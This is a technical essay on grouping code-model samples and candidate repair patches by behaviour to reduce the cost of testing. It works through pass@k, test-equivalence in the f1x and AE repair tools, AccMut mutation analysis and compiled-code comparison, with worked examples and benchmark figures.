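# Grouping code-model samples by behaviour to cut the cost of testing and auditing

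## Testing many programs: what it costs and what "equivalent" means

A code model is a language model that writes programs. It often writes different programs for the same request, so people who evaluate code models draw many programs for each task and test them all. Some of these programs differ only in their text, such as when one renames a variable or uses a loop instead of a library call. Grouping by behaviour means sorting programs into classes that behave alike, then running, judging or reading one member of each class (its representative) in place of the rest. The practice comes from automated program repair, where software searches for an edit that fixes a bug and may have tens of thousands of possible edits to try, a problem similar to testing hundreds of programs from a code model.

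### Drawing samples

An evaluation starts with a task, such as a sentence describing a function, and m tests, each consisting of an input and a way to decide whether the output is right. The evaluator draws n programs, called samples, from the model for that task. Testing them all takes up to n × m runs, since a sample that fails one test has failed the task and the evaluator may stop testing it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) established this procedure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and they drew 200 samples per problem from Codex, an early OpenAI code model. That makes up to about 250,000 runs for one model at one setting.

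The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes all tests. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, warn that some implementations use the number of tests where the number of samples belongs. Two submissions that each pass 40% of their tests then score 0.976 and 1.000, only because the first was run on ten tests and the second on five. Ten tests of one program all measure the same attempt, so they give no information about what the model would write next time.

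Samples differ because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a random draw picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks something other than the most likely token. This randomness affects how a program is generated. Once generated, most programs give the same output every time on the same input, though a program that draws random numbers or reads the clock may not. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) represents the model as a probability distribution over programs and each program as a deterministic function from inputs to outputs.

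One reason to draw so many samples is that passing programs can be rare. Chen and colleagues give the chance that a single Codex sample passes as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three HumanEval problems. On the third problem, ten samples will contain no passing program about 95% of the time, and 200 samples will contain none more than a third of the time. Over the whole benchmark, the share of problems solved rose from 28.8% with one sample per problem to 70.2% with 100.

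The same arithmetic applies to faults. Suppose a model writes a dangerous deletion command into one program in 10,000. An evaluator with 200 samples has about a 2% chance of seeing it, while users who request a million programs will receive about a hundred that contain it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes this gap in scale between evaluation and deployment. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Grouping can at best reduce the work of checking samples, not the number needed to find a rare fault.

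With coding agents, n is smaller again, because each sample is a long session in which the agent works through many steps and runs commands. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averages most scores over five trials and goes up to 15 per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports three trials per agent on that leaderboard, which still came to tens of thousands of long trials across models and effort levels. Three or five samples per task leave little to group. Meanwhile, the number of tests has grown. ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild an existing program, has over 247,000 tests for 200 tasks, so testing five samples of one task takes about 6,000 runs.

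### Three costs

Machine runs are the cost that grows as n × m. For short functions it is small. Ravuri and Amarasinghe execute every sample on every input and find those runs fast next to the calls to the model. Repository tasks are another matter, because each needs its own sandbox with the project's code in exactly the right state; Epoch AI mentions one set-up that took several hours with 32 machines in parallel. One evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, covers 500 tasks, each with a full agent session and its own test executions, as *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) points out. (The agent session is a cost too, often a large one. Grouping cannot touch it, since a program has to exist before anyone can compare it with others.)

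Testing also needs an oracle to decide which outputs are right, such as a reference answer, a contest judge's server or a person. Good oracles are expensive. OpenAI engaged 93 professional developers to check that SWE-bench's tests and issue descriptions were fair, according to *UTBoost* (2025). Cheaper oracles can accept wrong programs or reject valid ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that wrong programs commonly passed earlier benchmarks because the tests covered too little. Anthropic found valid solutions failing the hidden tests of another benchmark, DeepSWE, where the tests were often written around a single reference solution. If 200 samples give only six distinct outputs on some input, an oracle needs to judge only those six, and the saving could pay for a better oracle.

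People also have to read the code, because tests don't show whether it is maintainable or does something nobody asked for. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about code changes written by AI. The paper starts from the premise that code keeps getting cheaper to produce while reviewers' attention stays scarce. It cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Nobody will read 200 samples per task, but a reviewer might read eight representatives.

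A method may reduce one of these three costs without changing the other two, so it matters which one each use of grouping reduces.

### Three sorting functions

The answer depends on what "behave alike" means, and the literature uses at least four meanings. Take the task of sorting a list of integers in ascending order, and three attempts at it:

```python
def a(xs):
    return sorted(xs)

def b(xs):
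    return sorted(set(xs))

def c(xs):
    xs = list(xs)
    for i in range(len(xs) - 1):
        if xs[i] > xs[i + 1]:
            xs[i], xs[i + 1] = xs[i + 1], xs[i]
    return xs
```

Function `a` is correct. Function `b` throws away repeated numbers. Function `c` walks through the list once and swaps neighbours that are out of order; a proper bubble sort would repeat the walk until nothing moves. With two tests the results are:

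| Function | Output on [3, 1, 2] | Output on [2, 2, 1] | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 2] | pass, pass |
| `b` | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2] | pass, fail |
| `c` | [1, 2, 3] | [2, 1, 2] | pass, fail |

Two programs are **functionally equivalent** if they give the same output on every possible input. No two of these functions are equivalent, as the second column of outputs shows. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) uses a slightly more careful definition, which counts only admissible inputs and also requires the programs to agree on whether they finish. Counting only admissible inputs can change the answer. For example, if the task's input lists never contain repeats, `a` and `b` are equivalent. If `c` repeated its walk once for every element, it would be equivalent to `a` while sharing hardly a line with it.

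**Equal output signatures** are a weaker condition. An output signature is the list of outputs that a program gives on a fixed set of inputs. The three programs have the same signature on [3, 1, 2] alone, but their signatures all differ when [2, 2, 1] is added. Ravuri and Amarasinghe group samples by signature, which has the advantage that nobody needs to know the correct outputs.

**Equal verdict vectors** are a still weaker requirement. A verdict vector records only passes and failures on a fixed set of tests, so `b` and `c` now match, although their outputs differ and their bugs are unrelated. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent must find matching pairs among 200 programs, uses an answer key that counts two programs as a match when both pass the tests for the original problem. The paper acknowledges that this does not prove equivalence on every input.

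In *Partitioning Patches into Test-equivalence Classes for Scaling Program Repair*, Mechtaev, Tan and colleagues (2017) define **test-equivalence** for a single test, as any equivalence relation under which two related programs either both pass or both fail. Programs with the same verdict need not be related, so many relations qualify for the same test, from one that puts every program in its own class to one with just two classes, passing and failing. On the test with [2, 2, 1], such a relation may put `b` and `c` together but must separate `a` from both. In a survey of program repair, Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) require the same output on the test, a stricter condition that would separate `b` from `c`.

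Deterministic programs that are functionally equivalent have equal signatures, and those with equal signatures on the test inputs get equal verdicts, provided the oracle's verdict depends only on the output. This condition fails when a test also limits running time. If a test with a million numbers has a one-second limit, `a` will pass, but a bubble sort with identical output will time out.

### Why every method uses a substitute

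An evaluator would like to know whether two programs are functionally equivalent, but no algorithm can decide this for all pairs of programs. Take any program P and write a sorting function that first runs P, ignores the result, and then returns `sorted(xs)`. This function is equivalent to `a` exactly when P finishes. A general equivalence checker could therefore determine whether an arbitrary program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. Even when all programs halt, exact equivalence is coNP-hard in general, as Ravuri and Amarasinghe note, meaning it is at least as hard as checking that a logical formula holds under every assignment of its variables. It is still possible to prove equivalence for particular pairs, but somebody with 200 samples needs a relation that takes little computation to check.

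A cautious substitute is a sound relation, which never groups programs whose results differ but may miss some equivalences. "Identical apart from comments" is sound but weak, since it would separate `a` from a full bubble sort and so require some unnecessary runs. The opposite mistake is a merging error, which puts two programs in one class although they differ in a way that matters. Grouping by the output on [3, 1, 2] merges all three functions, and if `a` is the representative, the evaluator will record two broken functions as correct. Which differences matter depends on the purpose. Grouping `b` with `c` is harmless for counting correct samples, but it hides a bug from someone cataloguing the model's mistakes.

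Agreement on a finite set of inputs always carries this risk, which Ravuri and Amarasinghe quantify. If two programs disagree on a fraction δ of the inputs that the tester draws from, then m random inputs all fail to reveal the difference with probability (1 − δ)^m. They argue that most real defects affect a large fraction of the inputs, so a few hundred tests suffice. Whether that holds depends heavily on how the inputs are chosen. Functions `a` and `b` disagree on any list with a repeat. If the tester draws lists of three digits from 0 to 9, δ is 0.28, and ten lists fail to reveal the difference less than 4% of the time. If the three numbers range up to a million, δ is about three in a million, and even a thousand random lists fail to reveal it more than 99% of the time.

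Measured rates of merging errors vary just as much. *ScratchLens* (2026), a checker for the children's programming language Scratch, made no merging errors on 158 pairs of programs known to differ. By the usual rule of thumb for zero events (three divided by the number of trials), this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9% on programs like those. Verdict vectors look much worse on real repositories. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) examined 331 patches that had passed all their tests on SWE-bench Verified, so their verdict vectors contained only passes. Its tool flagged 109 divergences in behaviour, and execution confirmed 94 of them.

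The choice of relation also determines what work grouping can save, because each relation becomes available at a different stage. Output signatures exist only after every sample has run on every input, so they save no runs on those inputs, but they can save oracle answers and reading. Verdict vectors exist only after the oracle has judged the outputs, so they can save only reading. An evaluator could group samples on a few fast inputs and run the slow tests only on representatives, which saves machine time but accepts some merging errors. Saving runs without risking those errors requires knowing that two programs will agree on a test before running the second. Researchers in program repair, who had far more candidate patches than they could run, developed relations that make this possible.

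## Program repair: judging thousands of patches with one test run

An automated repair tool usually picks a suspicious line in the failing program, generates many replacements for part of that line and tests them one after another. Because the patched programs are identical everywhere else, f1x, a repair tool for C programs, can work out while running one patch on a test which other patches would get the same result. It then doesn't need to run those patches on that test. Mechtaev, Gao and colleagues (2018) explain the method in *Test-equivalence Analysis for Automatic Patch Generation* and evaluate f1x on 105 real bugs.

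### What the relation has to guarantee

A test t has two parts here: an initial state, which gives the values of the program's variables at the start, and an assertion that the final state must satisfy. The test-equivalence of the previous section is then a condition on an equivalence relation ~ over the set P of candidate programs:

> For any p₁ and p₂ in P, p₁ ~ p₂ implies that t gives p₁ and p₂ the same verdict.

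Such a relation divides P into non-overlapping classes, and running one patch from a class on t determines whether every patch in that class passes. Many relations meet the condition, so a tool's designer can choose one that takes little computation.

### Evaluating the alternatives during a run

Suppose the candidate patches differ only in one expression, such as the condition of an `if` statement. The value-based relation groups two patches on a test if their expressions take the same sequence of values during that test. Mechtaev and colleagues adapted this relation from mutation testing, in which a tool plants small bugs in a program to check whether the tests catch them.

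To find the classes, f1x runs one patch and carries along a list of all the alternative expressions. Each time the run reaches the edited place, f1x does the following:

1. It evaluates the patch's own expression in the current state and gets a value n.
2. It evaluates every alternative still on the list in that same state.
3. It strikes out the alternatives that gave something other than n.
4. It lets the run continue with n.

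The expressions left on the list at the end form the class. In symbols, each round applies a filter to the current set of expressions E:

> Π(σ, n)(E) = the expressions in E that have the value n in state σ

If the run evaluates the edited expression k times, the class is what remains after k of these filters.

The survivors need no run of their own. If the running patch uses the expression e and the alternative e′ survives to the end, the two programs differ only in that expression, so they reach its first evaluation in the same state. There e′ gives the same value as e, and computing it changes nothing else, so both programs continue from the same state. The same reasoning applies to every later evaluation, so both programs finish the test in the same state and the assertion gives the same result.

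f1x permanently strikes out an alternative the first time it disagrees with the running patch, even if the two would agree again later. After the disagreement, the alternative's own execution might have taken a different path, so its value in the running patch's state is no longer a reliable guide to its behaviour. If a test never reaches the edited place, f1x strikes out nothing, so all the alternatives form one class and one run covers them all.

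Each class applies to only one test. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should capitalise the first letter of a string. Its condition decides whether to capitalise the letter at each position i. On "aristotle", the conditions `s[i] == 'a'` and `i == 0` are both true at the first letter and false at the other eight, so they fall into one class. On "plato", they take different values, so f1x would put them in different classes.

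Evaluating the alternatives takes time, but usually much less than the test runs it replaces. Mechtaev and colleagues put the time for a single test of the PHP interpreter at one to ten seconds, and the time to evaluate a typical solution from a program-synthesis competition at about a microsecond. At that speed, evaluating 50,000 alternatives once takes 0.05 seconds, and the number of alternatives falls as the run goes on.

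### Five conditions for an odd-number counter

The paper has a small example that can be worked by hand. A program should count the odd numbers from 1 to i, but its condition is wrong:

```python
while i > 0:
    if CONDITION:
        c = c + 1
    i = i - 1
```

The test starts with i = 4 and c = 0 and expects c = 2 at the end, since 1 and 3 are odd. The repair tool can choose from five conditions.

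| Condition | Value at i = 4, 3, 2, 1 | Final c | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i >= 0` | true, true, true, true | 4 | fail |
| `c >= 0` | true, true, true, true | 4 | fail |
| `i % 2 == 1` | false, true, false, true | 2 | pass |
| `i % 2 == 0` | true, false, true, false | 2 | pass |
| `i > 2` | true, true, false, false | 2 | pass |

Suppose f1x runs the patch with `i >= 0`, which is true every time. At i = 4 it strikes out `i % 2 == 1`, at i = 3 it strikes out `i % 2 == 0`, and at i = 2 it strikes out `i > 2`. Only `c >= 0` survives, so one run has shown that both `i >= 0` and `c >= 0` fail. (They are not functionally equivalent. If c started at −1, `c >= 0` would never be true and the program would count nothing.)

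The other three conditions each have their own sequence of values, so the five conditions form four classes. Three of those classes pass, but two of them contain a wrong condition. These conditions, `i % 2 == 0` and `i > 2`, give the right total by counting the wrong numbers (4 and 2 for the first, 4 and 3 for the second).

Programs that pass the same test can therefore belong to different classes. f1x separates the three passing programs even though they have the same output. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) uses a coarser notion, calling two patches equivalent when they have the same verdict vector. On this one test, that would give two classes instead of four, but forming them requires knowing all five verdicts first. In return for the two extra classes, f1x can assign a program to a class before running it.

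### Inserted assignments

Fixing some bugs requires a new statement, such as an assignment the programmer forgot. Candidate patches can then differ in both the value they assign and where they assign it. The value-based relation compares only expressions at the same place, so Mechtaev and colleagues added a second relation for assignments at different places.

Their example is a bug in the compression program Gzip. Just before an `if` statement, the program sets `part_nb` to 0. Three of the candidate patches are:

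- A: insert `ifd = part_nb` before the `if` statement.
- B: insert `ifd = 0` before the `if` statement.
- C: insert `ifd = part_nb` inside the branch that runs when the condition is true.

A and B assign the same value at the same place, so the value-based relation groups them. A and C make the same assignment at different places, so they need the dependency-based relation. On a given test, this relation groups two insertions of an assignment `v = e` if each pass through one place has a matching pass through the other, and if between the two the program doesn't read or overwrite `v` or overwrite any variable in `e`. The assignment then stores the same value at either place, and nothing reads `v` in between. In the Gzip test, the program takes the branch and neither reads nor writes `ifd` or `part_nb` between the two places, so the relation groups A and C. On a test where the program skipped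 the branch, it would reach A's place but not C's, so the relation would not group them.

f1x finds these classes by watching reads and writes during the run. Every access that could make the position of the assignment matter ends one stretch of the run and begins another. For each stretch, f1x notes which of the possible insertion places the run passed. If the running patch made its assignment in that stretch, f1x keeps only the places in the stretch. If the patch made no assignment there, f1x strikes those places out, because an insertion at any of them would have stored a value that the running patch did not store.

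The tool then combines the two relations by following chains, which gives the transitive closure of their union. A goes with B by value and with C by dependency, so B and C also belong together, although they differ in both place and expression and neither relation connects them directly. Each link joins patches with the same verdict, so all patches in a chain share that verdict. f1x keeps a set of expressions for every possible place and computes the combined class in one run, without a separate run for each relation.

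### Reusing classes across tests

A repair must pass every test, and each test divides the candidates differently. For every test, f1x therefore keeps a record of the classes that passed and the classes that failed. It also gives each patch a cost, namely the number of nodes in the program's syntax tree that the patch adds, changes or deletes, so that it tries small edits first. The search repeats these steps:

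1. Take the cheapest remaining candidate.
2. If it belongs to a failing class of any test, discard it without running it.
3. Otherwise go through the tests. Skip each test for which the candidate already belongs to a passing class.
4. Run the candidate on each other test, compute its class during the run, and record that class as passing or failing. Stop at the first failure.
5. If the candidate has passed every test, either directly or through its classes, output it as a plausible patch.

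The counter shows how this saves runs. Suppose the costs rise in the order of the table, as they do in the paper, and we add a second test that starts with i = 1 and c = 0 and expects c = 1. The patch with `i >= 0` fails the first test, which also rules out `c >= 0` without another run. Next, `i % 2 == 1` passes both tests, so a search for one repair ends after three runs.

If the search continues, `i % 2 == 0` passes the first test and fails the second. The second test evaluates the condition only once, at i = 1, where `i % 2 == 0` and `i > 2` are both false. They therefore fall in the same failing class, and f1x discards `i > 2` without running it on either test, even though it would have passed the first. Exploring all five candidates takes five runs, compared with eight if each candidate is run until its first failure.

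Since f1x tries candidates in order of cost, the first repair it finds has the lowest cost in its search space. Prophet, a repair tool that ranks patches using a model trained on human patches, has no such guarantee. It first looks for a sequence of true and false values that makes the test pass, then for a condition that produces that sequence. To limit the search, it only tries sequences that begin with true and switch to false at most once. In the original one-test example, the correct condition produces false, true, false, true, which Prophet never tries, so it picks `i > 2` instead.

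### One bug in Libtiff

Libtiff is a library for handling TIFF images. In one revision, the condition that decides whether the library flushes compressed data is wrong, so one of the 78 tests fails. The developer fixed the bug by deleting one clause from the condition. f1x's search space contains 56,243 modifications of the condition.

On the failing test, those modifications form five classes, so five runs are enough to test all of them. For the whole suite, f1x needs 103 runs, while testing each modification individually takes 907,457 runs, even when stopping at its first failure. The full suite takes about eight seconds, or a tenth of a second per test, so individual testing would take roughly 26 hours and f1x's runs would take 11 seconds, excluding the time f1x spends evaluating alternatives.

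A tool can also save runs by exploring execution paths instead of patches. Angelix, an earlier repair tool from the same university, does this and needs 256 runs for the failing test and 1,320 for the suite. Each of the 256 runs follows a different sequence of true and false values for the condition. The 56,243 modifications produce only five of those sequences, so the rest of Angelix's runs on that test explore behaviour that no available patch would produce.

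The enumeration figure also implies that many modifications, at least 11,055, passed the test that exposed the bug. That test accounts for 56,243 of the runs. The other 851,214 can only come from modifications that passed it, and each of those modifications needed at most 77 more test runs.

### Results on 105 bugs

The 105 bugs come from eight C programs, ranging from the web server lighttpd, with 62,000 lines, to the network analyser Wireshark, with 2.8 million. Mechtaev and colleagues compared f1x with Angelix, Prophet and GenProg-AE, which skips patches it recognises as functionally equivalent. They also ran a version of f1x without grouping. Every run had a ten-hour limit, and each tool stopped at its first plausible patch.

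| Tool | Plausible patches | Same as the developer's patch |
|---|---|---|
| f1x | 49 | 16 |
| f1x without grouping | 29 | 8 |
| Prophet | 42 | 15 |
| Angelix | 28 | 10 |
| GenProg-AE | 27 | 3 |

(The f1x results for the eight programs add up to 48, although the paper prints 49 as the total.)

The comparison with the ungrouped version is the most informative, because both versions search the same patches in the same order. Grouping doesn't change which patches pass, so the 20 additional patches come from searching more of the space in ten hours. The comparisons with the other tools also reflect differences in which patches each tool can generate, and Angelix could not handle three of the eight programs. Prophet found almost as many patches that match the developer's as f1x did. Only about a third of f1x's plausible patches match, and others may be wrong. Faster testing cannot fix that, because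 the same patches would still pass the tests.

For Libtiff, f1x took 121 seconds on average to find a patch, compared with 1,262 for Angelix and 1,940 for GenProg-AE. f1x was also consistently faster than its version without grouping on the patches that both found. Their average times across the eight programs look similar because f1x also found patches that the ungrouped version missed, and these raise its average.

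In a separate experiment, the tools kept searching after the first plausible patch. f1x then judged 689,925 candidates per Wireshark bug with 620 test runs, or 1,112 candidates per run. For the compiler fbc, it judged 38 per run. The f1x project page advertises around 1,000 patches per run, which is near the top of this range. In normal use, where the search stops at the first plausible patch, f1x judges between 1.7 candidates per run (for PHP) and 184 (for Libtiff).

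The kind of edit matters as well. The next table gives averages over the 24 Libtiff bugs.

| Kind of edit | Candidates | Relation | Classes on the failing test | Runs for the whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an expression | 428,641 | value-based | 424 | 739 |
| Extend a condition with "and" or "or" | 48,942 | value-based | 87 | 154 |
| Put a statement under a new condition | 106,389 | value-based | 199 | 347 |
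| Insert an assignment | 17,181 | value-based | 3,436 | 5,983 |
| Insert an assignment | 17,181 | dependency-based | 1,809 | 2,308 |
| Insert an assignment | 17,181 | combined | 480 | 671 |

A class of changed expressions has about 1,000 members on average. For inserted assignments, the average is only five under the value-based relation alone, partly because it cannot group insertions at different places, and there are 121 places. Combining it with the dependency-based relation raises the average to 36 and cuts the number of test runs from 5,983 to 671.

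### What the method requires

The savings depend on four conditions:

- The candidates share one program and differ only in the edit. Otherwise they have no common state in which a tool could compare them.
- Each candidate makes one single-line edit from a finite space that the tool can list. f1x needs the alternatives in hand during the run, and it cannot produce patches that change several lines.
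- Evaluating an alternative expression has no side effects. f1x evaluates thousands of them in the middle of a run, and if one changed a variable or wrote to a file, it would disturb the run and every later comparison.
- The test is deterministic. The argument that a surviving alternative would reach the same states fails if the same program can behave differently on a second run.

Even when all four hold, the savings depend on how many different values an expression can take. A condition is either true or false, so many conditions produce the same value by chance. Expressions that produce strings will match less often, and Mechtaev and colleagues expect the value-based relation to work less well for them. They suggest grouping changes that make the program follow the same path, even if their values differ.

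f1x also leaves out one useful kind of edit. Prophet can copy a statement from elsewhere in the program and insert it at the suspicious line. These statements can be arbitrarily complex, and f1x has no way to group them into classes. A copied statement might call a function that changes many variables, so to find out what it does, a tool would have to execute it, record everything it changed and undo those changes before trying the next one. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Patch Validation for Program Repair with Interception-Based Execution Scheduling*, later built a tool for Java that does this when the possible changes are few enough. It still needs one shared codebase in which each patch replaces one or a few statements.

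Programs that a code model writes independently are even further from meeting these conditions. In the previous section's sorting example, `a` calls a library function, while `c` walks through the list swapping neighbours. No point in `a` corresponds to the midpoint of `c`, so a tool has nothing to compare. It could treat the entire function as the edited expression, but then it would have to run every program on the test input, and the method would save nothing.

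Sharing a test run could still save time when each sample supplies one small function for a large project with slow tests. If the functions have no side effects, a tool could run the test with one sample and evaluate the other 199 on the same arguments at every call. Samples that return the same values as the first at every call would get the same test result, and the tool would need to run the slow test again only for the rest.

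## Finding equivalent programs before or during a run

f1x needs a test run for every class, because it learns which patches belong together while one of them is running. AE, an earlier repair tool, groups patches by inspecting their code before it runs anything. AccMut, a tool from mutation testing, lets programs share a run for as long as they behave alike and separates them when they start to differ. A third method compares compiled code, and unlike the other two it also works on programs that have no common origin.

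### Three rules that need no test run

*Leveraging Program Equivalence for Adaptive Program Repair* (Weimer, Fry and Forrest, 2013) introduces AE, designed as a faster alternative to GenProg, a repair tool that deletes statements from a faulty program or copies in statements from elsewhere in it. AE is the method behind GenProg-AE, one of the tools that f1x outperformed. Weimer and colleagues took more than 500,000 of GenProg's program variants, grouped the variants for each bug by their test output, and found that on average 99% were redundant. They had to run all the variants to learn this, so the finding shows how much testing could be avoided but doesn't provide a way to avoid it.

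AE uses a stricter relation that it can check without running anything. Suppose a program contains these two lines:

```c
n = 5;
print(n);
```

AE treats edits to them as equivalent under three rules:

| Rule | Edits in one class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Insert `k = 0;` between the lines, copied from line 40 of the program or from line 90 | Both copies give the same source code |
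| Dead code | Insert `n = 0;` before the first line, or insert nothing | The first line overwrites `n` before anything reads it |
| Reordering | Insert `k = 0;` before, between or after the lines | Neither line reads or writes `k` |

For the dead-code rule, AE works out at each point in the program whether anything can still read a variable's current value. For the reordering rule, it lists what each statement reads and writes, including memory and system calls. Two neighbouring statements can swap places if neither writes anything the other reads or writes. Pointers complicate this in C, since `*p = 0` may or may not write to `n`, so AE also analyses what each pointer can point to.

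AE compares each new candidate with a representative of every class it has already tried, and skips the candidate if one of the rules shows that the two are equivalent. The rules are sound for what a program computes, but they ignore running time and memory use. They also miss many equivalent programs, so AE would test `k = 0;` and `k = k - k;` separately. AE also can't group two conditions because they happen to agree on one test, as f1x does. But AE's classes hold for every test, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each one.

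### How much AE saved, and why

Weimer and colleagues tested AE on the 105 bugs that Mechtaev and colleagues later used to evaluate f1x. AE repaired 53 of them with single edits, while GenProg repaired 55 with up to ten edits per patch and twice the computing time. On the 45 bugs that both tools repaired, the three rules cut the number of possible single edits by 88%, from 7,899,073 to 922,492.

The total number of test-suite evaluations on those 45 bugs fell from 3,252 with GenProg to 186 with AE. One evaluation is as many test runs as the suite has tests. A single bug in the compiler fbc accounts for 1,953 of GenProg's evaluations and fewer than two of AE's. Without that bug, the reduction is about sevenfold instead of seventeenfold.

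Grouping is only one of two causes of AE's saving in tests. The other is that, for each candidate, AE first runs the test that has failed most often so far and stops at the first failure. Weimer and colleagues don't measure the two effects separately, but their figures for the PHP interpreter give a good idea of their sizes. On 20 PHP bugs, AE tried 3,099 candidates and ran 163,274 tests, while GenProg tried 700 candidates and ran 1,918,170 tests. AE tried about four times as many candidates with about a twelfth of the tests, so its saving on these bugs must come from its choice of tests.

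A rough calculation can separate the savings from test ordering and from grouping. The 20 successful patches each had to pass the whole suite, which averages 7,671 tests, so they account for about 153,400 of AE's test runs. The other 9,900 or so runs eliminated about 3,080 bad candidates, at roughly three tests each. AE's rules had made the PHP search space ten times smaller. If AE had instead tried ten times as many candidates and eliminated each bad one just as quickly, it would have run about 252,000 tests. On that assumption, test ordering reduced the number of runs by a factor of between seven and eight, and grouping reduced it by a further factor of about 1.5.

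The same applies to an evaluator who stops testing a sample at its first failure. If bad samples fail early, most of the runs go to samples that pass, and skipping duplicates of the bad ones saves little. Cost also doesn't fall in proportion to the number of runs. At 2011 cloud prices, the 45 repairs cost $4.40 with AE and $14.78 with GenProg, only a threefold saving, because the tests that AE prioritises take longer than average.

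### Sharing a run until the programs differ

In mutation testing, a good test suite should make every altered copy of the program (every mutant) fail, while a repair tool looks for one variant that passes every test. Both require running many near-identical programs. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *Faster Mutation Analysis via Equivalence Modulo States*, introduced AccMut to reduce this work for C programs.

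AccMut extends an older method called split-stream execution, which starts a single process for all the mutants. When the process reaches a mutated statement, it forks: the operating system copies it in its current state, and the copy continues with the mutant's version of the statement. Mutants therefore share only the part of the run before their mutation.

AccMut lets them share more. Whenever a process reaches a place where the mutants it represents have different statements, AccMut does the following:

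1. It tries out each version of the statement on the current state and records what the version would change, without changing anything yet.
2. It groups the versions that would make the same change.
3. If there is more than one group, it forks a new process for each additional group.
4. Each process makes its group's change and continues on behalf of all the mutants in that group.

When a process reaches the end of the test, its result applies to every mutant it still represents. This is sound because each mutant has gone through the same states it would have gone through if run alone. Forking takes little time because the copy shares the original's memory until one of them writes to it. AccMut handles files in a similar way.

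Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a function that has three mutants, M1, M2 and M3:

```c
int foo(int a) {
    int res = 0;
    a = a + 1;                     // M1: a = a << 1
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        a = a / 2;                 // M2: a = a + 2    M3: a = a * 2
        res += time_consuming(a);
    }
    return res;
}
```

The test calls `foo(1)`. M1 shifts the bits of `a` one place to the left, which doubles it. The value of `a` then develops as follows:

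| Point in the run | Original and M1 | M2 | M3 | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first assignment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| First pass through the loop | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Second pass through the loop | 0 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

M1 never needs its own process, because 1 + 1 equals 1 × 2. M2 and M3 split from the main process together on the first pass, because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2, and from each other on the second. The slow function runs twice on the first pass and three times on the second, for a total of five calls. Running the original and the three mutants separately would take eight calls. Split-stream execution also takes eight, because all four programs have their own process before the first call.

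f1x would put M2 and M3 in different classes and run both from the start, since their values differ on the second pass. AccMut at least saves the part they have in common. However, it never brings processes back together, so two that later arrive at the same state both continue to the end. It also takes a shortcut with function calls, comparing the function and its arguments instead of everything the call would change. This misses calls that have the same effect with different arguments, but it never groups calls whose effects differ.

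Wang and colleagues tested AccMut on eleven C programs with 337,122 mutants and 20,736 tests. AccMut took 1 hour and 10 minutes in total, while split-stream execution took 3 hours, or 2.56 times as long. A simpler baseline, which compiles all the mutants into one executable and runs each from the start, took 10 hours and 28 minutes, or 8.95 times as long.

The 2.56-fold speedup is a better measure of what grouping adds than the 8.95-fold speedup, which depends heavily on skipping mutants that a test never reaches. On average, the simple baseline executes 30,647 mutants per test, split-stream execution 2,747 and AccMut 978. The drop from 30,647 to 2,747 comes entirely from skipping mutants whose altered line doesn't run in that test. In the text editor Vim, the average test reaches fewer than 1% of the mutants, so split-stream execution cuts the time from over three hours to about two minutes,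 and AccMut cuts it to just over one minute.

On 100 tests each of two small programs, AccMut's bookkeeping added 79 instructions for every instruction of the programs themselves. AccMut still outperformed the other two methods, which have their own overheads. It only works on single-threaded programs, and it cannot copy a database or a network connection when it forks.

### Comparing compiled code

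A compiler can find some equivalences without any special analysis. Papadakis, Jia and colleagues (2015), in *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, compile two programs with the same settings and compare the resulting files. If the machine code is identical, the programs are equivalent. This finds more equivalences than comparing source text, because an optimising compiler simplifies expressions and removes assignments whose values are never read, so different sources can compile to the same code. Programs with identical machine code also do the same work, so for tests with a time limit this check is safer than AE's rules.

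Papadakis and colleagues compared the compiled code of 129,161 mutants from six C programs. About 7% compiled to the same code as the original program, and another 21% were duplicates of other mutants. To find out how many equivalent mutants this method misses, they also ran it on 990 that people had identified by hand. It recognised about 30% of them with compiler optimisation on and 10% with it off.

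The analysis took less than three seconds per mutant at the highest optimisation setting, and compilation took up 99% of that time. The comparison therefore adds almost no time for anyone who already has to compile the programs for testing, although compiling at the highest setting takes about five times as long as compiling without optimisation.

Results vary by language. *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* (Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues, 2017) repeated the study for Java, where 5.7% of the mutants matched the original program and 5.4% were duplicates. The method recognised 54% of the known equivalent mutants. These rates come from programs that differ by one small edit, so independently written programs will probably match less often, unless the task is so short that there are few ways to write a solution.

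### Which checks work on samples from a model

Text and compiled-code checks work on any set of samples, because they need only the programs themselves. They also take little compute on large sets, because an evaluator can compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of each program and group the programs whose hashes match. For 200 samples, this avoids comparing 19,900 pairs.

Many code benchmarks use Python, whose standard compiler does little optimisation, so comparing compiled code will find fewer equivalent programs there than in C. A simple alternative is to parse each sample, discard comments and layout, rename local variables consistently and compare what is left. This would group two sorting functions that differ only in their local variable names. Like comparing compiled code, it would miss equivalent programs that use different algorithms.

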